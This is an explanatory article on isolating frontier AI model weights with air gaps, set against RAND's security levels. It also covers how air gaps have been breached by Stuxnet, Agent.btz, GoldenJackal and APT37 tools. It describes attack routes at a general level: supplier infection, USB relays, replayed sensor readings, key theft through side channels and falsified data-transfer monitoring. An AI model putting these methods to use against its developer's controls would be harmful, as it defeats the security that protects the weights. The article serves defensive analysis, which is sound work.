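# Air-gapped networks for frontier AI model weights, and how air gaps have been breached

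## What an air gap is and what it has to protect

An air gap is the separation of a computer network from every outside network, so that data enters or leaves only when a person carries it. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and operators of industrial plants use air gaps where theft or sabotage would harm them more than the inconvenience of working offline. Security researchers have more recently proposed similar isolation for frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, because someone who copies the right files from a developer's servers gets more or less the whole model. Isolation suits these models less well than military secrets, which can sit in a vault for years, because an AI developer wants to keep training its model, experimenting on it and serving it to paying users.

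### Weights, and why a copy is enough

A large AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them little by little until the model's output is good, so the weights hold what the model has learned. Someone who steals them gets the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND that supplied much of the vocabulary in this field, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

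According to RAND, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run a stolen copy of the weights. The computing power is for inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. RAND put its cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, about four to every three words) for the models of the day. The architecture is the plan of how the weights fit together. Many employees have to know it, an engineer can memorize it and leave, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

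Someone who steals unencrypted weights can run the model on their own, and the developer cannot see the requests, refuse them or switch the model off. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, makes a similar point about models whose developers publish the weights on purpose: people can run them on their own or rented machines without sharing any data with the developer, which limits how far anyone can monitor use and misuse.

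Frontier model weights are large files. A model with 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights), each stored in 8 bits, or one byte, fills 2 terabytes (TB). At 16 bits per weight, it would fill 4 TB. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4 also takes up terabytes.

Disk makers count bytes and network engineers count bits per second, so estimating a transfer time requires multiplying the number of bytes by eight. The 2 TB model is 16 trillion bits, and a line that carries one billion bits per second needs 16,000 seconds to move it, or about four and a half hours. Without the conversion, the estimate would be 33 minutes.

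### What counts as an air gap

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) strictly defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data "only manually, under human control". Shirey's example is a person carrying a disk across a room from computer A to computer B.

Taken literally, this definition leaves it unclear whether wireless links count, since two laptops on the same Wi-Fi have no cable between them. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, quotes a suggestion by Ben Wilson, on the mailing list of an industry standards group, to add the words "or wirelessly". With that addition, the definition is clear enough that an air gap allows no network link, wired or wireless.

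Others use the term more loosely. TechTarget's *air gapping* lists "logical air gaps" as one type, in which encryption and access rules separate systems that share a network. These may be decent protection, but they fail Shirey's test, and a software flaw or a stolen password can be enough to let an attacker across.

A firewall doesn't create an air gap either. It sits on a live connection and blocks the traffic its rules forbid, but permitted traffic still flows automatically, along with anything an attacker disguises as permitted traffic.

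A data diode is stricter. The *Data Diode* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers any device that lets data travel in one direction only. *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks*, a page by the vendor Owl Cyber Defense, explains that one circuit can only send and the other can only receive, so the hardware itself rules out a return path. The risk depends on which way the diode points. If it points inward, it can deliver software updates to a protected network, and malicious code with them, but no data can leave by that route. A diode that points outward can send logs to a monitoring team, but it can also carry stolen data out.

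A cross-domain solution is a guarded link between networks of different sensitivity, such as a secret one and an unclassified one. NIST's *cross domain solution* entry describes it as a controlled interface for moving or accessing information, by hand or automatically. The guard on the link inspects what arrives and filters out what policy does not allow. In the US government, the National Security Agency's National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office oversees these systems. A good guard may well be safer than a careless air gap, where employees carry USB drives in and out and nobody checks them.

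"Isolated network" is the wider term. It covers a network with an air gap and also one with only a few tightly controlled links.

It is harder to classify a company's protected network that has no internet connection but is linked to a second protected site by an encrypted line. If the two sites count as one network, no outsider's computer is on it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls such a network air-gapped, but leaves open whether the line can be secured against a state. Shirey's definition suggests that the two sites are not air-gapped from each other, because data crosses automatically over a physical connection that leaves the building. Over a long distance, that connection probably runs through ducts and equipment that other people control. An attacker who taps the line sees only scrambled data, but can also send data to the encryptor, the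 device that scrambles it. A flaw in that device or a stolen key would let the attacker in. An encryptor has a far narrower job than a firewall, but the separation still depends on it working as intended, so "isolated" is a safer word for this network than "air-gapped".

### The three steps of an attack

Disconnecting a machine is appealing mainly because malware that spreads over the internet cannot reach it and attackers cannot send it remote commands, according to *A Look at the Threats to Air-Gapped Systems* by the security company Trend Micro. An attacker therefore has up to three separate jobs: get code in, control it once it is there, and get data out.

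To get code onto an isolated machine, an attacker first has to reach it. RAND describes two routes. The attacker can do it in person, or can infect an internet-connected computer and wait for someone to move a USB drive from it to the isolated machine. The machine must then run the code, either because a user opens a file they should not have or because the code exploits a flaw that requires no user action. RAND considers the problem after that point broadly the same as on any connected computer.

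Control means sending instructions and getting reports back. This takes a fraction of a second over the internet, but each exchange across an air gap may have to wait for the next drive. An attacker who knows the target well can write all the instructions in advance and do without control.

Data can leave an air-gapped network on removable media, over a permitted link or through a covert channel. NIST defines a covert channel as an unintended or unauthorized channel that lets two cooperating parties pass information in violation of a system's security policy. In work on air gaps, the parties are usually malware inside the network and a receiver nearby, and the channel is something never meant for communication, such as heat, sound, light or radio noise. A side channel needs no cooperation from anything inside, because the equipment leaks information simply by running, for instance through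 its electricity use.

| Step | Direction of data | Sabotage | Theft of weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Get code in | Inward | Necessary, unless an insider does the damage | Usually necessary, though an insider may copy files without it |
| Control the code | Both ways | Optional | Optional, but useful for finding the files |
| Get data out | Outward | Unnecessary | Always necessary |

Stuxnet, the most famous attack across an air gap, arrived on infected USB devices and altered industrial controllers in Iran without network access, according to the security vendor OPSWAT. That was enough for sabotage, but a thief must also get the data out. Past sabotage is therefore good evidence that code can get into isolated networks, but rather weak evidence that 2 TB of data can get out of one.

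### RAND's security levels and the attackers behind them

How strong the isolation must be depends on who is attacking. RAND's 2024 report introduced the scale that most people now use. It defines five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each numbered to match the class it should withstand. The scale is based on literature and interviews with about thirty experts in government, the security industry and AI companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attacker classes unchanged.

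| Level | Attackers it should stop | Upper limit of one operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
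| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions, one year, $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources |

A "top-priority operation" is an operation of up to roughly the strength in the last row, backed by infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades, and by help such as legal cover and the interception of communications. RAND means the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. The 1,000 people include spies and specialists in physical break-ins as well as hackers. The $1 billion is the budget for the one operation and does not include the decades of earlier investment.

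RAND defines SL5 as the level of a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by those institutions. This wording is more cautious than that for the four lower levels, where RAND writes that a system "can likely thwart" the attacks in question.

Isolation first appears near the top of the scale. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave and isolated storage for the weights. Its SL5 benchmark requires a "completely isolated network", with transfer rules that would stop even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

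The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about all of this. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels are best read as a rough average of informed opinion, since no one has publicly tested them.

Developers still fall some way short. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a December 2026 *Financial Times* report that both companies were at or just below level 3. The rating comes from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, so the exact level is uncertain.

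### Keeping the model in use, and the help that size may give

RAND's requirement of complete isolation at SL5 does not apply to weights in production use, which covers most of what a developer sells. Customers expect to reach a model online at any hour, so the machines holding its weights must receive requests and send answers all day. Researchers need to fine-tune and study the model, and they keep bringing in new code and data. RAND called for new hardware, with an interface built specially for AI work, so that production models could meet SL5 too. The main question about air gaps for frontier models is whether isolation can hold against a top-priority operation while customers and researchers are using the model.

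The size of the weights may make them easier to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast weights with algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model, which can leak in a short conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. Nobody can memorize 2 TB of weights, and a developer can keep them in a few places and watch how much data leaves those places. RAND assumes that large files make theft easier to notice or prevent.

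How much a model's size protects it depends on the route out. A covert channel carrying 1,000 bits per second would take about 500 years to move the 16 trillion bits of the 2 TB model, and only extreme compression of the weights would make that short enough for a spy to wait. But a pocket-sized drive can hold 2 TB, so size gives almost no protection against a person who can walk out with one.

The large size of model weights does not protect the keys to them. RAND reports that many consider it infeasible to leak full weights through a side channel, because the throughput is too low, but warns that an attacker could use one to steal a key that decrypts the weights or grants access to them. The longest key in AES, a standard US government cipher, has 256 bits. A side channel carrying 1,000 bits per second could leak it in about a quarter of a second. The attacker would still need the encrypted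 weights, but those may be stored on a backup disk or sent between two sites, where the developer was relying on encryption to protect them.

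## How Stuxnet got code into an isolated plant

Stuxnet is malware that attackers used between about 2007 and 2010 to sabotage the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in Iran. The plant ran thousands of centrifuges, tubes that spin fast to enrich uranium gas, and the computers controlling them had no internet connection.

Security companies have analysed Stuxnet's code and published how it works. The human side of the operation is much less clear, and Aanonsen (2025) warns in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* that the record rests on "opaque and selectively available sources". Most researchers attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, partly because unnamed officials described the operation to the *New York Times* reporter David Sanger.

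*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes the earliest known version of Stuxnet, which was in circulation by November 2007 and closed valves in the plant. The later versions, from 2009 and 2010, changed the speed of the centrifuges instead and spread far more aggressively.

### The suppliers infected first

Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the computer's name, network and time of infection to a log inside its own file, so every copy carries a history of the machines it passed through. The security company Symantec collected 3,280 copies of the later versions. Its *Stuxnet Dossier* traces about 12,000 infections to ten initial ones at five organizations, all with a presence in Iran.

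Symantec did not name the five. Kaspersky, another security company, identified them in *Stuxnet* (2014) from the network names in the logs, with varying confidence.

| Organization | Business | Initial infections | Kaspersky's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foolad Technic | Automation for steel and power plants | June 2009, April 2010 | High |
| Behpajooh | Industrial automation | June 2009, March 2010, May 2010 | High; the network had the company's name |
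| Neda | Automation for power, cement and oil | July 2009 | "Beyond any doubt" |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | Industrial automation | July 2009 | "Practically confident" |
| Kalaye Electric | Centrifuge development | May 2010 | The likelier of two candidates |

Four of the five were automation firms, whose engineers program the kind of equipment that Stuxnet attacked. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the attackers deliberately infected contractors to avoid the plant's own defenses, because contractors had weaker security and good reasons to visit. Sooner or later, one would carry an infected laptop or USB stick inside and plug it in. Langner considers such unwitting helpers much more important than the few insiders who mean harm.

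It is less clear how Stuxnet reached the suppliers. The attackers compiled the June 2009 version only about 12 hours before it infected Foolad Technic, which Kaspersky thinks almost rules out a USB stick. That interval is based on computer clocks, which Symantec warns may have been wrong. Symantec concluded that someone had put the same infected USB stick into three computers at another organization, probably Kalaye Electric.

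### The crossing into the plant

Stuxnet's spread from the suppliers to Natanz is inferred. Symantec offers an account that it calls speculation, in which a contractor or insider, willing or not, brings the worm in, and a removable drive finally carries it to a computer that never connects to an outside network. Langner (2011) found Symantec's analysis of the early spread plausible but could not check it without the data. Kaspersky says only that the supplier route "was probably successful".

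According to Langner, someone had to install the 2007 version directly on an engineer's computer, or bring in an infected project file (the file that stores a controller's program) and have an engineer open it. Later versions needed less help from people because they could copy themselves between ordinary Windows computers. Langner suspects that by 2009 the attackers had lost access to the people or laptops that carried the first version, or that a contractor they could not reach had installed the equipment they now wanted to attack.

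The 2007 carrier may have been an agent of the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service. In 2019 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that the agent had infiltrated the plant and introduced the virus, according to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019). The Dutch site Computable reports that the agent was an Iranian engineer who posed as a mechanic for a front company and brought in a USB stick in September 2007.

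In 2024 the same newspaper instead identified the agent as a Dutch engineer working for a transport company in Dubai, and one source said he had installed a water pump with Stuxnet on it, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian*. Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, would not confirm the pump because the matter is still classified. Langner responded that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". The Dutch interior minister, answering members of parliament in *Vragen van het lid Sneller (D66)* (2024), cited a legal duty of secrecy and neither confirmed nor denied Dutch involvement.

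The 2007 version of Stuxnet could barely spread by itself, which fits well with a person having carried it into the plant. The evidence for who that person was and what they carried comes only from one newspaper's sources, and the newspaper's two accounts disagree. The evidence that suppliers were infected is much stronger, but those infections date from 2009 and 2010, so they may well be part of a separate crossing of the air gap.

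### The spread through Windows computers

Inside the plant, Stuxnet had to reach the computers that engineers use to program industrial controllers, the small, rugged computers that run valves and motors. These programming computers are ordinary Windows machines, often laptops, and many are never connected to a network.

Symantec counted four Windows flaws that Stuxnet could use even on fully updated machines, because Microsoft had no patch for them. One let code run automatically from a removable drive, one let it spread through the Windows printing service, and the other two gave it more control over a computer it had already reached. Only two of the four were new when researchers found them in Stuxnet, although writers often call all four "zero-days", meaning flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Other malware had used the removable-drive flaw in November 2008, and a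 security magazine had published details of the printing flaw in April 2009.

The attackers also signed some of the worm's drivers with digital certificates stolen from two hardware companies, so Windows accepted them as legitimate. Copies on the same local network could update one another without contacting the attackers. Symantec's researchers think the attackers expected the key computer to have no outbound connection and therefore built everything needed for the sabotage into the worm.

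Screening incoming files would probably not have caught the 2007 version. Langner says it looked much like a legitimate or pirated project file, except that it lacked a copyright notice and license terms. In 2007, someone submitted a sample to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Later versions behaved much more strangely, and VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian company, noticed one in June 2010.

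By September 2010 Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, some 60% of them in Iran, but the outbreak is poor evidence that anything left the Natanz plant. Kaspersky traces the worldwide outbreak to Behpajooh, the supplier infected in March 2010. From there the worm reached a network that probably belonged to Iran's largest steelmaker, and then thousands of other machines. A popular story holds that the worm also crossed the gap outward, when an engineer's laptop picked it up from an infected controller at Natanz. Langner points out that a laptop could not have caught the worm that way, because an infected controller held only the sabotage code and none of the code for spreading.

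### The search for one configuration

Stuxnet altered a controller only if the controller's setup matched the intended target. The 2007 version looked for a large Siemens controller that managed valves and pressure sensors for up to six cascades, which are groups of centrifuges joined by pipes. Each cascade had 164 centrifuges, so six had 984. The later versions looked for a smaller Siemens controller that managed the motors of one cascade, and for enough motor power supplies from two particular makers, one Iranian and one Finnish.

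The attackers clearly knew the plant well and, if it was Natanz, knew things about it that international inspectors did not. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found a motor frequency of 1,064 hertz in the published analysis of the code. A government official had given their institute the same figure for Iran's IR-1 centrifuge in 2008. They could not confirm that Natanz used the two makes of power supply, and neither could the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited regularly.

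According to Langner, once Stuxnet was on the controllers, it used normal features of the Siemens products and did not need to exploit any further flaws. A patch could not have removed those features quickly. But the attack was fragile because it was so precise. Langner says the valve attack would have become useless when Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades.

The attackers also could not call off the attack. Langner found nothing in the worm that could disable the code on infected controllers. In August 2010 Iran blocked the worm's connections to the attackers' servers, and after that the worm ran without outside control.

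### False readings in the control room

The valve attack first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. The code then closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave, and replayed the recording in a loop to operators' screens and automatic alarms while the pressure rose. Langner says Symantec later verified this part of his analysis. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that the attack, which hit six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant, could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

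The speed attack was cruder. It spun the rotors at up to 84,600 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 15 minutes, against a normal 63,000. About a month later, it commanded them to slow to 120 rpm and speed back up, over 50 minutes. The attack suspended the controller's normal program, so the last speed reading stayed in memory. Because rotors normally hold a constant speed, the unchanging reading looked normal. Many accounts wrongly describe Stuxnet as replaying recorded data during this attack, including Aanonsen's, which describes operators watching weeks-old recordings. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

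### How many centrifuges Iran lost

The usual figure of about 1,000 centrifuges comes from Albright and colleagues, who noted that Iran replaced roughly that many in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692 installed. IAEA reports from the time show 11 of 18 cascades disconnected in one section of the plant.

Iran's centrifuges normally broke at a rate of up to 10% a year, according to officials close to the IAEA. At that rate the plant would have lost about 220 in three months, so losing 1,000 is well above normal. But a bad batch of parts could also explain the losses, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months. Albright and colleagues called their report preliminary.

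Others are more skeptical. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". The Cato Institute, a US think tank, points out that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold from 2008 to 2013. Langner estimates a two-year delay, but concedes that nobody outside knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected and that the problems of 2009 could have had another cause.

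The fact that Stuxnet got in matters more for judging air gaps than how much damage it did. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said in November 2010 that enemy software had created problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". The head of Iran's atomic agency said his staff had caught the virus before it did harm. Both had reasons to play down the damage, but neither denied that the code had got in.

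### Sabotage and theft as tests of an air gap

A capable state could probably use the same supplier route to get code into an AI developer's isolated network, because a data center depends on outside firms for its chips, cooling, software and repairs. The code could then corrupt the weights or alter training without sending any data out of the network.

According to SecurityWeek, Hayden reportedly told one of *de Volkskrant*'s sources that Stuxnet cost $1 billion to $2 billion, but two well-known security researchers doubt it. Symantec guessed that the code took five to ten core developers about six months, plus testers and managers. Much of the effort probably went into intelligence and rehearsal, since Langner argues that the attackers must have tested on a working cascade with real uranium gas. If Hayden's reported estimate is right, Stuxnet cost at least the $1 billion that RAND allows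 for an SL5-class attack. Rehearsing an attack on an AI model would probably cost less, because anyone can rent servers and download an open model to practice on.

Stuxnet is weaker evidence about theft because it sent out so little data. Its routine reports came only from machines that could reach the internet, and contained little more than addresses, computer names and software details. If 100,000 machines each sent 1 kilobyte, a generous estimate, one round of reports would total 100 megabytes. The 2 TB model is 20,000 times larger and would have to be sent out from inside the air-gapped network.

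Small secrets, such as encryption keys and technical know-how, are easier to steal. The attackers must have obtained details of the plant's design before they could write the code, and Symantec suggests that an insider or earlier malware may have stolen them. Kaspersky notes that Stuxnet also collected engineering project data from the computers it infected, including the suppliers' computers.

False readings like these could also hide the theft of model weights. If a developer measures outgoing data on a computer that an attacker can alter, the attacker can make the total look normal while sending the weights out. The attacker would still need a channel out of the network, such as the answers the model sends to customers.

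## How spies have carried data out on USB drives

A USB drive that brings malware into an air-gapped network, as one probably did for Stuxnet, can also carry stolen data back out. Security companies have documented nearly twenty sets of espionage tools that work this way. The best-known early example is Agent.btz, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) that the US National Security Agency (NSA) found on classified military networks in October 2008.

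### Agent.btz and Operation Buckshot Yankee

In the official account of how Agent.btz got in, *Defending a New Domain* (2010), William Lynn, then US deputy defense secretary, wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the worm on a flash drive, and that someone plugged the drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), which drew on interviews with two dozen officials and others, reports a different likely scenario, in which someone in Afghanistan used a thumb drive in an infected computer at an internet cafe and then in a classified machine. In another version, the drive was lying in a parking lot, but Kaspersky could not say whether this was true. Investigators collected thousands of thumb drives but never found the one that started the infection.

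In all of these versions, someone with legitimate access plugged in a drive. Lynn said in a talk, as reported by Federal News Network, that the person was moving data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Such transfers are routine on isolated networks and hard to eliminate, because the people who work on them need data from outside.

Agent.btz reached SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret material, and JWICS, which carries top-secret material. Nakashima describes such networks as typically air-gapped. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) says that both had very limited connections to the public internet. If so, "isolated" describes them more accurately than "air-gapped".

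The worm copied itself onto any thumb drive plugged into an infected computer. When the drive went into another computer, a Windows feature called autorun could start the worm without a click. The worm also put a file named thumb.dd on each drive. Kaspersky found that this file stored activity logs and information about the infected computer when the worm could not send them directly to the attackers over the internet. If the drive later went into another infected computer, the worm there copied the file onto that computer. Information could therefore move from an isolated computer to a connected one without the user noticing.

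But the container held descriptions of computers, not documents. According to Nakashima, the worm could steal documents only after receiving instructions from a master computer on which files to take and how to send them.

A young NSA analyst discovered it after noticing its requests for those instructions coming from inside the classified network. The analyst's team wrote a program that answered the requests with an order to shut down, and the program worked on a test server the day after the NSA briefed senior officials. The military called the clean-up Operation Buckshot Yankee. Staff had to take infected computers offline, clean them and reformat their hard drives, and Shachtman says the whole effort took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer more than a month later.

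The Pentagon also banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010. Officers in the field objected because many relied on the drives to download combat imagery and share reports.

Nobody has established how much Agent.btz took, if anything. Lynn described only a possibility, calling the infection a "digital beachhead" from which data "could be transferred" to foreign servers. Officials told Nakashima that no evidence had emerged that the worm had reached a master computer or delivered secret documents to an enemy. An officer who worked on the clean-up told Shachtman that it was unclear how much information the worm had grabbed and whether it got out. This lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a theft over the internet, because network monitors cannot detect a thumb drive in someone's pocket. Kaspersky believes that tens of thousands of drives around the world contain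 thumb.dd files, and a later espionage tool, Red October, searched drives for them.

Some of the officers involved doubted that a spy agency was behind the attack. Symantec had rated the family of worms that Agent.btz belongs to as a very low risk, and Agent.btz spread far beyond the military. In 2013, Kaspersky still detected it on 13,832 users' machines in 107 countries. US officials suspected Russia, which denied it. Lynn insisted on a link to a foreign intelligence service. He conceded that Agent.btz was not the most capable threat but argued that this was the point, and a fairly crude worm had indeed got onto a top-secret network.

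### ESET's study of 17 frameworks

The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known malware frameworks for air-gapped networks, including Agent.btz. A framework is a set of malware components that work together. After debating what to include, ESET's researchers settled on malware with a covert, offline way of communicating between an air-gapped computer and the attacker, either in both directions or only outward.

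All 17 frameworks attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to move data across the gap. All were used for some form of espionage, and at least one was also used for sabotage. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut files or autorun files on the drives, either to get onto the first isolated computer or to spread to others. In the ten years before the study, researchers discovered more than ten critical flaws related to Windows shortcut files, all of which Microsoft had to patch.

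The finding about espionage follows partly from the inclusion rule. The rule excludes malware that damages a system without sending data back, and cases where a person copies files by hand.

The finding about Windows offers AI developers limited reassurance. Most servers that train and run large models use Linux, so these tools would not run on them unchanged. But the spies behind the 17 frameworks mostly wanted the contents of office computers, which usually run Windows, and spies who wanted model weights would presumably write tools for Linux.

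In most of the frameworks, which ESET calls "connected", the attacker first infects a computer that has internet access, usually by ordinary means such as a malicious email attachment. Malware on that computer waits for someone to plug in a USB drive, then copies the attack code onto it. The computer later sends stolen data from the drive to the attacker and, in the better frameworks, passes commands back.

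The rarer "offline" frameworks use no internet-connected computer. An agent or helper on site prepares the drive, may have to start the malware by hand, and collects the stolen data. The Hacker News (2021) lists Brutal Kangaroo, EZCheese and ProjectSauron as examples.

About half of the frameworks could only send data outward, so their operators had to decide in advance what to steal and could not update the malware once it was inside. The others could also receive commands, though most supported only a few, such as stealing files that match a pattern or running a program from the drive.

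### A drive's round trip at an embassy

GoldenJackal is a little-known espionage group that attacks governments and diplomats in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia. ESET found one of its connected frameworks at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus, where the group had used it since at least August 2019. ESET could not tie GoldenJackal to any state, though a term in its code hints at Russian-speaking developers. The framework worked roughly as follows:

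1. The malware is already on an embassy computer that has internet access. When someone plugs in a USB drive, a worm copies itself to the drive, along with a program that ESET calls GoldenDealer. The worm probably hides a real folder on the drive and takes over its name and icon.
2. Someone carries the drive to an air-gapped computer and opens what looks like the folder. The click installs GoldenDealer, which writes a description of the computer to the drive, including its users, running processes and installed programs.
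3. The drive goes back to the connected computer. GoldenDealer sends the description to the attackers' server, which replies with programs for the air-gapped computer. GoldenDealer hides these on the drive.
4. The next time the drive is in the air-gapped computer, GoldenDealer runs the programs. This time nobody has to click on anything.
5. Another program copies documents to the drive. When the drive returns, a tool called GoldenRobo on the connected computer gathers them into a ZIP file and uploads it.

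ESET has never seen the worm in the first step or the copying program in the last. It inferred the worm's behavior from the group's later tools. Something must have put the files on the drive, so ESET inferred that a copying program existed.

Each exchange has to wait until an employee happens to carry the drive across. If the copying program arrives on the drive's second trip in, no documents leave until the second trip out. GoldenDealer identifies drives that travel between the two networks by changing one character in a drive's startup record when the drive is in a connected computer, and a different character when it is in an air-gapped one. It exchanges data only through drives that have both changes.

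GoldenRobo took Office documents, PDFs, images and archives, and ignored anything more than seven days old. It also took certificates, private keys and configuration files for virtual private networks (encrypted links into an organization's network). The keys may worry an AI developer most, because one of them might unlock encrypted weights.

GoldenJackal used a second toolset from May 2022 to March 2024 against a government organization in a European Union country. Some infected computers collected files, while others passed them along or sent them out. One tool copied files from USB drives if they were no larger than 20 megabytes and no more than 14 days old. It ignored those limits for files whose names contained words such as "pass", "login" or "key". Another tool filtered newsletters and press releases out of stolen email. GoldenJackal then sent the stolen files out as Outlook email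 attachments or uploaded them to Google Drive, so the transfers looked like normal office traffic.

The evidence that the second toolset crossed an air gap is weaker than the evidence in the embassy case. ESET says the part that spread by USB drive could have attacked air-gapped systems, but that GoldenJackal had not built it specifically for that.

### Newer cases from North Korea and Japan

The best-documented new toolset belongs to APT37, a hacking group backed by North Korea. The security company Zscaler discovered it in December 2025, and *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes how it works. One component hides the user's files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names. Clicking a shortcut starts a renamed copy of the legitimate interpreter for the Ruby programming language, and the interpreter loads the malware. A second component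 uses the drive to carry commands in and stolen data out, storing both in a hidden folder that imitates the Windows recycle bin. Each command carries an identifier for one victim's computer, and only that computer executes it.

APT37 could therefore control an air-gapped computer almost like a connected one, but more slowly. Park does not identify an air-gapped victim, however. The attack's decoy document was an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article, which suggests that at least one target was someone interested in North Korean media.

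Malware reached a closed military network in Japan, but there is no evidence that it stole anything. *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026) summarizes a Nikkei Asia investigation based on leaked army documents. The army received counterfeit USB drives in March 2024, during relief work after an earthquake, and used them for nearly a year. In February 2025, staff at a regional headquarters noticed a computer running slowly. Investigators tested eight drives and found the same malware on six. Staff had plugged the infected drives into more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data, including troop movements.

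The infection happened even though the army already had rules for scanning drives on receipt and again during use, according to Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026). Staff may not always have followed the rules, since Japan's defense ministry now intends to enforce mandatory virus scanning, according to Cluley. The ministry says the malware was an old type that only copied itself and neither sent out data nor contacted anyone. Investigators matched it to a strain that a US company had linked to a Chinese hacking group. This does not show that China targeted the army, because online shops were selling drives with the same malware to the public for 30 to 50 percent less than genuine ones. The origin of the army's drives is still unclear. Leaked documents name the government of Ishikawa prefecture as the supplier, but the prefecture found no record of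 buying them. The army has since acknowledged the infection, and Nakanishi's *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident* (2026) reports that the government will survey how local authorities use USB drives.

### How much data left

Published accounts describe in some detail the kinds of file that the tools looked for, but contain very little about quantities. Ramsay, a framework ESET uncovered in 2020, is typical. According to *Ramsay Malware* (Schneier, 2020), it gathered Word, PDF and ZIP files in a hidden folder, and ESET could not find out how the files left the isolated machine.

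| Case | What the tools looked for | Amount known to have left an air-gapped machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent.btz, 2008 | Computer details and logs; documents if instructed | None confirmed |
| Ramsay, 2020 | Word, PDF and ZIP files | Unknown |
| GoldenJackal, embassy, from 2019 | Documents, images, archives and keys up to 7 days old | Unknown |
| GoldenJackal, EU government body, 2022–24 | Documents up to 20 MB and 14 days old; files with names suggesting passwords or keys | Unknown |
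| APT37, found 2025 | Computer details; files the operators ask for | Unknown; no confirmed air-gapped victim |
| Japan's army, 2024–25 | Nothing, according to the ministry | None, according to the ministry |

No publicly known case of USB malware includes a figure for the total data stolen, and none appears to have moved terabytes. The malware's file limits suggest much smaller thefts. The 2 TB model would have to be split into 100,000 files of 20 MB, and GoldenJackal's tool would normally have skipped a file of weights as too large. Trend Micro's *USB Thief Malware Targets Air-gapped Systems* describes a tool capable of stealing "huge volumes of data", but there is no known case of it stealing that much.

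USB drives can carry out far more than 20 MB. A single modern drive can hold terabytes, enough for the whole model. The spies in these cases took less because they wanted documents, which are small.

Size does make a connected framework much less practical. An infected office computer would have to upload 2 TB without anyone noticing, which would take 100,000 emails at 20 MB each. The unwitting carrier would also have to leave the drive plugged in for about five and a half hours just to copy the data at 100 MB per second, a fairly typical speed for an external drive. An offline operation avoids most of these problems, because an accomplice can leave the drive in overnight and nobody has to upload anything from the victim's offices.

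People with legitimate access can also take a lot of data without malware. Nakashima notes that the defenses adopted after Agent.btz did not prevent the transfer of "massive amounts of information" from a classified network to WikiLeaks, for which the government charged an Army intelligence analyst. ESET's inclusion rule excludes such thefts, so its 17 frameworks understate how much data has left classified networks.

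### The tools that nobody has found

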